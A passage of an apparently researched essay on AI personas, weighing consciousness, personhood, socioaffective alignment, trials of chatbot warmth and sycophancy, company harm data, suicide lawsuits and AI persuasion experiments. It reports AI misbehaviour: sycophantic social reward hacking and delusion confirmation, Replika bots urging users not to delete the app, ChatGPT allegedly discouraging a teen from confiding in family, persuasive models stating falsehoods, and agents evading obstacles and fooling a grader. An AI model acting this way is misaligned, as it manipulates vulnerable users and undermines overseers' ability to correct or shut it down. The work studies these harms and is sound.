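People could also err in either direction. Protecting machines that feel nothing might waste money and make dangerous systems harder to switch off, while ignoring machines that suffer could be enormously cruel, since a company can run many copies of one model. Some prominent theories connect consciousness with features that engineers could probably reproduce, although scientists don't agree on which theory is right. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) lists AI suffering as a major risk beside human disempowerment, depravity and geopolitical instability. Its recommendations include not building conscious AI on purpose, which Suleyman would presumably accept, and research into tests for consciousness. His own proposal would make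 a model's statements about its feelings useless as evidence, because a model trained to deny having feelings will deny them whether or not it has any.

Suleyman can reply that there is no evidence that present systems are conscious, and that even debating the question encourages people who are already confused. That is a fair argument for companies to be careful about what they say, but it doesn't support his unqualified claim that AIs cannot be people or moral beings. By making that claim, he answers the question he wants to set aside.

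### Personhood without consciousness

Leibo and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, try to avoid the question in another way. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community grants for practical reasons, and they think it can grant parts of the bundle separately. A court can seize a ship to settle a claim when the owner is out of reach. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017, partly to bring Māori and Western legal traditions together. Nobody had to believe the ship or the river was conscious. A court might likewise seize the funds of an AI agent that kept doing business after its owner died.

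People also grant personhood informally, without deciding to, and companies can exploit this. Leibo and colleagues describe companion AI that remembers birthdays, keeps a stable personality and shows invented weaknesses, such as a need for rest. A user may respond to these signals of a relationship with the sense of obligation she would feel towards a friend. Lonely people are more likely to want such a product and are easier to manipulate. The company profits from making its AI seem like a person, while families and courts have to deal with any quarrels that follow. Leibo and colleagues would therefore have regulators try to reduce conflict between humans rather than base policy on the machine's supposed feelings.

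Leibo and colleagues also fear that treating machines as people could lower the standing of humans. Someone might let an assistant handle her diary and draft her emails, then manage her professional relationships and suggest her goals, until all she does is approve its plans. In another scenario, fakes become so common that people must keep proving who they are with biometric scans. Poor people might then sell their credentials to AI systems, and others might come to see the poor as less authentic. The researchers present these scenarios as possibilities and do not estimate how likely they are.

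Their approach looks useful for deciding who pays when an ownerless AI causes damage, but less useful for questions about suffering. Leibo and colleagues mention that Aristotle did not count women or slaves as legal persons. Most people today would say he was wrong, not just that later societies found a more useful arrangement. A welfare researcher could say that a community might be wrong about AI in the same way. Leibo and colleagues would answer that no hidden fact settles what counts as a person, so communities have to choose. That may be true of personhood, but it is much harder to believe that a community chooses whether an AI feels pain.

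### Relationships that change what people want

Kirk and colleagues' own argument begins with alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want. The usual approach treats a person's goals as fixed. Developers find out what the person wants, train the system to provide it, and use the person's feedback to correct mistakes. But a long relationship with the system can change both what the person wants and the feedback they give. Kirk and colleagues use the term *socioaffective alignment* for aligning AI with human goals while accounting for how the user and the system influence each other.

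Suppose a man asks an assistant in January to help him see his friends twice a week. The assistant is good company, and by June he would rather talk to it than go out. If the developer then asks him whether the assistant gives him what he wants, he says yes and rates it five stars. The assistant has failed by the standard he set in January, but the developer can't tell this from his rating, because the relationship has changed the standard he uses to judge it.

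Kirk and colleagues call one cause of this *social reward hacking*. In ordinary reward hacking, a system gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Their example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. A chatbot can similarly use affection or flattery to get longer conversations or better ratings, while harming the user's long-term wellbeing. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user rather than be truthful, can develop without anyone planning it. It seems to be an example of social reward hacking, because developers train models partly on users' approval.

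Kirk and colleagues expect users to perceive a relationship with an AI when each side's behaviour affects the other, when earlier conversations shape later ones, and when a replacement would not be the same, so not every conversation counts. Most chatbots had little memory at the time of writing, so many conversations began with no shared history. Kirk and colleagues expected bonds to deepen as assistants became more personal and took on more tasks, because a user who left would lose both a familiar voice and practical help.

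They describe three resulting dilemmas and connect each with a basic psychological need. People need to feel competent. An assistant that writes a student's essays may please her but leave her unable to write one herself, so its developers have to decide when it should make her do the work. People also need autonomy, the ability to make choices that are really their own. An assistant that knows a user well can help him choose between jobs, but over time it may also shape what he wants from a job. Finally, people need to feel connected to others. A companion chatbot may comfort someone who is lonely, but it may also make human company seem like too much trouble, since other people disagree and have their own needs.

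In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) judge relationships with AI assistants by values that matter between humans: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. They consider a relationship inappropriate if it harms the user directly, limits the user's personal growth or exploits emotional dependence, or if the user comes to rely on the assistant for practical matters and its developer has made no adequate commitment to the user's needs. They also point to an imbalance of power, since an assistant can play on a user's feelings but cannot be hurt by the user's anger or disappointment. They recommend that developers avoid designs that create emotional dependence, and suggest learning from therapists, whose professional rules combine friendliness with some distance.

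Rules of that kind depend on knowing what role the AI is playing. Earp and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, observe that people judge conduct by the relationship it occurs in, so a boss may give orders to an employee but an employee may not give orders to a boss. A general-purpose assistant has no settled role. Manzini and colleagues imagine a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and begins to confide in it. The rules for a tutor no longer quite fit, and nobody has decided that the rules for a counsellor should apply.

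One objection is that friends, teachers and novels also change what people want, and most people are glad of it. A developer who overrules a user's present wishes in favour of the user's "real" interests is being paternalistic, and may choose the interests that suit the company. Kirk and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell legitimate change from undue influence. They propose that systems help users notice patterns they would not endorse if they were aware of them. In the example above, the assistant could remind the man in June of what he asked for in January and let him decide. But he may say that he has simply changed, and nobody, including Kirk and colleagues, has a test for whether he is right.

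### Large models as social technology

In all the arguments so far, the AI is treated as someone, or at least as something that people will take for someone. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues think this is a mistake, and that people who fear superintelligence make it too. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), they argue that large models belong with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know, and are not agents with aims of their own.

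One of their examples is a market price, which sums up a vast amount of detail about production and demand in a single number that buyers can act on without knowing the details. The summary is *lossy*: it discards information, so nobody can work back from the price to the facts behind it. A language model summarises an enormous body of text in a comparable way and can then rearrange it on request. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly dealing with the thousands of people whose letters the model learned from. The character that seems to write the letter is a convenient fiction, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors to fictional characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

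If they are right, the important questions are what a model leaves out and who gains from that. Farrell and Shalizi pursue these questions in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe how traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix in just enough good grain to lift poor grain into a higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how such a technical-looking system allowed it. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar struggles over AI. For example, when a government uses a language model to summarise public comments, the summary will probably include the common complaints but may miss the unusual one that reveals a new problem.

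Farrell and Shalizi use the same reasoning to argue against the idea that a superintelligent system could replace a bureaucracy. During the Second World War, American officials had to weigh military needs against civilian ones without a common unit for comparing them, and more computing power would not have provided one. Officials at every level spend much of their time making such compromises, which Farrell and Shalizi regard as political decisions that no machine can eliminate through optimisation.

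The agents of 2026 are a serious difficulty for this account. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that large models merely sample and generate text and images, and that making them bigger would not turn them into agents, though some other kind of AI might become one. But language models were behind the attacks of summer 2026, and they looked for ways around obstacles, which a library catalogue doesn't do.

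Farrell and Shalizi wrote before those attacks and deal with agents only in passing, but they could answer that such an agent is still a statistical model whose output some software carries out, and that markets and bureaucracies also do damage nobody intended. Their essay describes something like the attempt to fool the grader that led to the Hugging Face attack. Provincial officials in China, whose superiors judge them on economic statistics, find ways to improve the statistics. But this answer implies that a social technology can reach a target by means no person chose, which anyone worried about losing control of AI would find just as alarming as an agent. Farrell and Shalizi say that they are not trying to predict the future, and their account is more helpful on who benefits when an institution adopts AI than on what an unsupervised system will do.

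### The reply from capability

Defenders of the capability framing can accept much of this and still rank the danger lower. They can argue that people can recover from the harm done by bonds with today's chatbots, because a user can stop, a company can retrain or withdraw a model, and a legislature can ban a design. People could not, by definition, take their power back after an AI takeover.

They can add that these relationships reach further as AI becomes more capable. ELIZA could not remember its users or manage their money. Most of the features on Suleyman's list are capabilities, and Kirk and colleagues expect bonds to deepen as assistants learn to do more. Leibo and colleagues suggest that AI could become more charismatic than almost any human. If they are right, a future persona would be dangerous largely because of its abilities. Bostrom took roughly this view of social manipulation.

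This second point is strong, and people who hold the social framing mostly grant it. The claim about recovery is weaker. It is untrue of a user who dies, and Manzini and colleagues mention a man who killed himself in 2023 after long conversations with a chatbot about his fears for the environment. For a whole society, recovery depends on enough people wanting to change course. People who fear a takeover usually assume that humans will want to switch the system off and be unable to. The man who gave his assistant five stars in June has no wish to switch it off, though he could do so at any time.

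Kirk and colleagues connect his situation with *corrigibility*, the safety principle that people should be able to modify or shut down an AI system without it resisting. They note that Replika chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. They also note that users have grieved when companies closed companion services, so a system may be hard to shut down even if it does not resist.

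## How much harm do relationships with AI personas do today?

The man who came to prefer his assistant to his friends was an invented example. Since 2025, researchers have had several thousand people talk to chatbots in controlled trials, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published counts from real conversations. Doctors and courts have also dealt with cases of people who became delusional or died after long exchanges with a chatbot. The trials are the best evidence of what chatbots cause, but they last a month at most and mainly involve ordinary adults. The most serious harms appear in individual cases, which are the weakest evidence of how often such harm happens.

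### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot.

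On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Neither change is strong evidence about chatbots' effects, because everyone in the trial used one and the time of year could have had the same effect. The differences between groups were small, and some were the opposite of what critics of humanlike design would expect. For the same amount of use, people who typed were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who talked to either voice. The coefficients for loneliness were only 0.03 and 0.04, on a score from 1 to 4. Personal topics slightly raised loneliness but lowered dependence, compared with a free choice of topic.

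Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, from one minute a day to nearly 28, rather than being randomly assigned a time, so heavier use may not have caused these outcomes. Some people may have talked more because their month was going badly. The same doubt applies to the finding that people who saw the chatbot as a friend socialised less.

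A British trial came closer to testing the persona itself. Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the work on socioaffective alignment, ran it with colleagues at Oxford and AISI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compares five versions of Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how strongly they tried to form a relationship. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. To make the versions, the researchers trained a *steering vector*, a set of adjustments to those numbers that makes the model joke, claim feelings and show interest in the user. Adding the vector made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder. Users could not easily talk the model out of its character, as they might have if it were only following written instructions. In a check with 297 people, the model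 stayed almost as coherent, so the trial varied the persona with little change in this aspect of capability.

A representative sample of 2,028 British adults then each talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In their first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with a warm version scored 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended, and by the end they were 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. They also moved 14 points towards seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool, and 5 points towards believing that AI really is conscious, though most still did not believe it.

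Most of these effects peaked with the moderately warm version, and the warmest version put people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the neutral setting to that peak.

A month with a warm version of the AI made no detectable difference to people's health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health, covering depression, anxiety and wellbeing, and another for loneliness and social connection. Their margins of error rule out average effects larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. The topic mattered slightly more than the warmth. People who discussed emotional subjects ended with marginally worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. A comparison with 1,506 others who had only one conversation suggests that emotional talk did no direct harm and political talk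 did some good, though the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random.

An average can hide a minority who fare badly. Kirk and colleagues found that 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more over the month while liking it less, a pattern that resembles early dependence. They estimate that one extra person develops this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. For a warm version combined with emotional topics, they estimate one extra person in every 11.

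These are patterns in questionnaire answers, not diagnoses. Chance alone would produce a result as strong as the one-in-23 figure about one time in 40. The trial also compared warm AI with cold AI, so it provides little evidence about whether these people would have been better off with no AI.

### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also harm people who aren't attached to it, by giving them bad advice about other people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models flatter users. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the author of each post to be in the wrong, but the models took the author's side 51 per cent of the time on average.

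The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with a model set to either endorse or disapprove of their conduct. People who got endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. Imagined quarrels produced larger effects. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after disapproving advice, compared with 50 per cent after endorsing advice. Participants also trusted the endorsing model more and were more willing to use it again.

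These experiments had no neutral adviser, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore compare people told "you were right" with people told "you were wrong", and part of the gap may come from criticism doing good rather than approval doing harm. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions just after a single exchange, and nobody followed the quarrels to see whether they lasted longer.

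In a single exchange, at least, the harm from an AI's advice seems to come from its content, whoever appears to be giving it, which makes the social framing harder to support. In one experiment, participants read advice in either a warm, humanlike style or a flat, mechanical one, and the style made no detectable difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make peace. In another, people who were told that a human had written the advice rated it as better and more trustworthy, but its flattery swayed them no more than it swayed people who thought it came from an AI. These experiments were too short to show whether months of familiarity would change that.

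### Comfort and treatment

There is also trial evidence of benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, found that a short conversation with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as one with another person, and better than watching videos. People who talked to a chatbot every day for a week also reported feeling less lonely. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit.

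The British trial found no improvement in loneliness, but it measured something different. De Freitas and his colleagues mainly recorded how people felt around the time they talked to the chatbot, while Kirk and colleagues used health questionnaires to look for a lasting change. They also found that mood was slightly better after conversations with a warm model than with a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. Their participants were a cross-section of the public, and many were presumably not very lonely to begin with and had little room to improve. A month-long trial with isolated people could turn out better or worse.

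Chatbots designed for treatment have stronger results. In 2025, Dartmouth researchers tested Therabot, a chatbot they had trained on therapeutic conversations written for the purpose, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, the people using it had improved more than those on a waiting list, though that is an easy comparison to beat because people on a waiting list get no attention. The result still counts against the idea that emotional reliance on a machine must do harm. Staff watched the conversations for signs of danger, and the trial doesn't show that an unsupervised general chatbot would work as well.

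The most striking claim of benefit comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 30 said the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. They may well be right, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have recovered without the app or how many other users it made worse. Reports of deaths also lack a comparison group.

### What the companies see in their own data

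The trials involved a few thousand people, too few to tell us much about rare crises. OpenAI can look for them among hundreds of millions of users. In October 2025, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* announced changes to how the chatbot responds to people in distress. According to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns*, the company estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent showed signs of planning or intending suicide, and 0.15 per cent showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

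OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The percentages therefore correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning and 1.2 million with signs of strong attachment. Some people will be in more than one group, so the figures can't be added.

OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is an estimate of how many users showed signs of a crisis, whatever they had come to ask about. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* wrongly describes them as people turning to the chatbot for mental health help. The estimate also doesn't measure whether ChatGPT contributed to their condition, since someone in a manic episode may have been manic before opening the app.

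Counting rare events among so many users is also error-prone. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000. The method could also miss people who hide their symptoms.

OpenAI reported that the share of acceptable answers to prompts about psychosis rose from 27 per cent before a ChatGPT update to 92 per cent after it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The error rates do not represent ordinary use, because OpenAI built its new mental health tests around cases its models were getting wrong, as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains. Expert reviewers found a smaller improvement. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that they counted 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from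 the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. None of these figures measures whether users fared better.

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study from Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to sort and rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over one week in December 2025. They were looking for *disempowerment*, meaning that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or having acted against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so they mostly rated the potential for each of these, from none to severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a minor error counted as mild, and confirming a delusion counted as severe.

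Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer. The overall rate is low partly because much of Claude's use is technical. Software development made up about 40 per cent of conversations, and fewer than 1 per cent of those showed moderate or severe potential of any type, compared with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

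Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 per cent, or about one in 5,600, a user had acted on the AI's guidance in a way that did not reflect their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

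The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so. The ratings are also rough. The AI rater came within one severity level of a human rater in more than 95 per cent of test cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

The belief cases resemble the sycophancy experiments. Claude seldom invented the falsehood. More often, users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, Claude agreed emphatically, and they built on its agreement. Actual harm was more common when users were strongly attached to the AI, and also when they treated it as an authority. This somewhat supports the social framing, although troubled people may simply be more likely to do both. Attached users were nearly always attached to Claude itself, as they experienced it, rather than to a named character they had created.

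In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher approval rate than average. So did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval was below average where users had acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed this.

Risky conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't determine why, because Claude changed over that period and the people who leave ratings may have changed too.

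### Deaths and delusions

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

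Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT began as his homework helper and became his closest confidant, that it discouraged him from letting his family see his distress, and that it gave him information about methods of suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safety measures, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be partly true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still be dangerous to talk to.

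Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. In one published case from California, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through an AI. The chatbot first told her that this was impossible, but later reassured her that she was not crazy. Her doctors could read the transcripts, which are better evidence than a patient's memory of what a chatbot wrote. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

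Cases like these can show how a harm might develop, and sometimes that a product failed in a way its maker should have prevented, but they can't show how often chatbots cause harm. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many people used chatbots in a similar way without harm, and how many would have become ill or died even without a chatbot. Lawyers and journalists learn about the people who were harmed and have no reason to count the rest.

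### The psychotic episodes that would have happened anyway

A 2019 review of studies from many countries put the rate of new psychotic disorders at about 27 per 100,000 people a year. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At that rate, roughly 216,000 of them would have a first episode each year, or more than 4,000 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Some would talk to it as they became ill, and it would appear in their delusions, much as radio and television did in earlier patients' delusions. A journalist could therefore find hundreds of true and alarming stories even if chatbots never made anyone psychotic.

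The same arithmetic makes a real harm easy to miss, so the absence of a visible increase in psychosis is not much reassurance either. Suppose that 1 per cent of users, or eight million people, talk to ChatGPT very heavily, and that this doubles their risk. They would have about 2,160 extra first episodes a year. That is a serious harm, but it would raise the total among all users by only 1 per cent, which national health statistics would be unlikely to reveal.

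OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is compatible with ChatGPT causing some psychosis or none. Surveys suggest that around 0.4 per cent of people have a psychotic disorder in any given year, which would be 3.2 million of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's figure is well below that, as one would expect if many people with the illness show no sign of it in a week's messages. The true baseline is also uncertain, because ChatGPT's users aren't a random sample of the population. Young adults are at higher risk of a first episode, while people who are already severely ill may use the app less.

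Researchers could get better evidence by following heavy chatbot users and people with similar histories who aren't heavy users, and by checking whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first. For now, it seems likely that chatbots have worsened some people's delusions, because the transcripts show delusions getting worse during the conversations and the sycophancy experiments show a milder version of the same process in ordinary people. Nobody knows whether this has happened to hundreds of people or hundreds of thousands.

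### From individual harm to catastrophe

Even the higher number would not amount to the kind of catastrophe that people who fear an AI takeover have in mind. Tobacco kills millions of people a year without threatening anyone's control of the future. Harm from chatbots would threaten that control only if it pushed large numbers of people in the same direction or weakened society's ability to correct the problem.

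The evidence so far doesn't show that these relationships lead users in a common direction. The delusions in the Claude study included persecution by relatives, surveillance by intelligence agencies, divine missions and dead people who were secretly alive. People with such different beliefs have little reason to act together, although the "spiral" personas that some users spread online are a partial exception. Developers can also still change their products, as OpenAI's October update shows.

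But attachment can make such changes harder. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes how users mourned when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. One wrote, "I lost my only friend overnight." Cheong, Chen and colleagues asked 13 researchers at an AI safety workshop about this reliance, and slightly more than half thought it was not fundamentally different from earlier dependence on technology. The group conceded that it can seem a softer concern than misaligned superintelligence, but shared the worry that chatbots will make human company seem like too much trouble. That would be a change across a whole society, which a four-week trial could not detect.

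Nate Soares connects today's harms to a catastrophe differently. He told the Guardian in September 2025 that the Raine case should warn people about much more powerful systems. OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to encourage a teenager's suicide, and had trained it to do the opposite. Soares argued that if developers can't reliably get the behaviour they intend from a chatbot, they should not expect to get it from a superintelligence, whose mistakes would be far worse. He treats the boy's relationship with the chatbot as a symptom of this problem, so his argument fits the view that AI risk is mainly about capability.

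Soares is right that OpenAI did not intend the behaviour described in the complaint, and that a developer's good intentions are not enough. But the failure has a fairly ordinary explanation, sycophancy, and both Sharma and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues found that users tend to approve of it. A company that knows this can change what it rewards in training. Soares could answer that OpenAI made its repairs after people had been hurt, and that a superintelligence's failure might leave nobody able to make repairs.

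That answer depends on a part of his argument that the Raine case doesn't test. According to the complaint, ChatGPT went along with a boy who was already in despair. An AI that took control of the world would have to pursue something its users had not asked for, and continue when they tried to stop it.

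## When AI changes people's minds, is it capability or rapport that does the work?

An AI that people were trying to stop might try to talk them out of it. Bostrom lists persuasion among the abilities that could bring an AI power, and Harari fears it from an artificial friend. If persuasion depends on capability, a better model should change a stranger's mind in one conversation, whether or not the stranger likes the model. But if it depends on rapport, a warm chatbot that has talked to its user for months should be much more persuasive than a chatbot without that rapport making the same arguments.

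Researchers have tested the first prediction on tens of thousands of people and the second hardly at all.

### Separating size, training and tailoring

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in Science, reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

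Larger models usually get better training too, so comparing small and large commercial models would not show whether size or training mattered. The researchers took open models of very different sizes and trained them all on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. They also compared models of equal size with different training. They randomised which model each person was assigned, which of eight strategies the model was told to follow, and whether it received personal information about that person.

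| What changed | Average gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different training by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| Selecting the replies most likely to persuade, in open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the replies most likely to persuade, in commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
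| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model scored highest. This made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no detectable effect on persuasiveness.

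Larger commercial models were not reliably more persuasive than smaller ones, so size alone does not determine persuasiveness. The later GPT-4o's success is also hard to explain, because the researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed. The new training may have made the model friendlier as well as better at arguing.

Personal information helped surprisingly little. The researchers tried three methods, all of which gave the model a person's opinion and reasons. Two also gave it details such as age and party. None added more than a point. That is good evidence against the fear that AI will win elections by tailoring its arguments to each voter. It is weaker evidence about relationships, because a friend knows much more about someone than their age and party, and that person cares what the friend thinks.

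### Facts, true and false

Telling the model to use facts persuaded people more than any other strategy. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length before arguing, comes closest to building rapport, but it was one of the weaker strategies and did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the differences between conditions. However, the researchers randomised the instructions and not the number of claims, so this association may partly reflect something else, such as an air of expertise.

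Models that made more claims also made more false ones. When the researchers told the later GPT-4o to use facts, an AI fact-checker rated 62 per cent of its claims accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points and produced about 22 claims per conversation. Of those claims, 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

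The falsehoods don't seem to have helped persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the falsehoods is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of good ones.

*Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia et al., 2025) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons and leaves them able to make an informed choice, from manipulation, which often works by giving them false beliefs. A chatbot that gets nearly a third of its facts wrong partly persuades and partly manipulates, even if nobody meant it to deceive.

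### Debaters and canvassers

None of this shows whether AI persuades better than skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared six commercial models with several groups of humans. They did not tell the people being persuaded whether they were chatting with a human or an AI.

The AI moved people's views on policy by about 13 points. Members of the public moved them by 4.7 points. Professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved them by 6.9, and 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. The best human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, at 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win a £1,000 prize.

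Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

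That suggests the AI won mainly by delivering more information, not by understanding people more deeply. The limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 or 7. Because enjoyment and feeling understood also fell, the test does not completely separate information from rapport.

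In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked to Claude gave about 21p more. The researchers had told Claude to explain what donations achieve, but participants also rated it as more empathetic and enjoyable than the canvassers.

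Facts alone may not explain how AI gets people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how much AI conversations changed people's attitudes and how much they changed their behaviour. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the worst way to get them to sign a petition.

Most of the change in attitudes faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating.

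The researchers did not test speech, face-to-face meetings or high-stakes decisions, and experienced politicians or negotiators might do better than debaters. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Messages from friends can be unusually effective, so the AI may not be more persuasive than someone people already know and trust.

### Voters and conspiracy theories

Votes are harder to change than opinions on policy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025), people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. More than 2,300 Americans took part in 2024. After talking for about six minutes to a chatbot that backed the other side's candidate, supporters of one party moved an average of 2.3 points towards that candidate and supporters of the other moved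 almost 4, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though larger than he would expect from campaign adverts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the trial, reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later and lists factual information among the strongest predictors of success. Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not apply to a real campaign.

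AI had a longer-lasting effect on belief in conspiracy theories, which is often thought to be impossible to change. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand reported in Science in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their own choosing by about a fifth. Two months later the reduction was just as large. The chatbot tailored its case to the specific evidence each person had given, not to their personality. Later research found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

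### Warmth, memory and time

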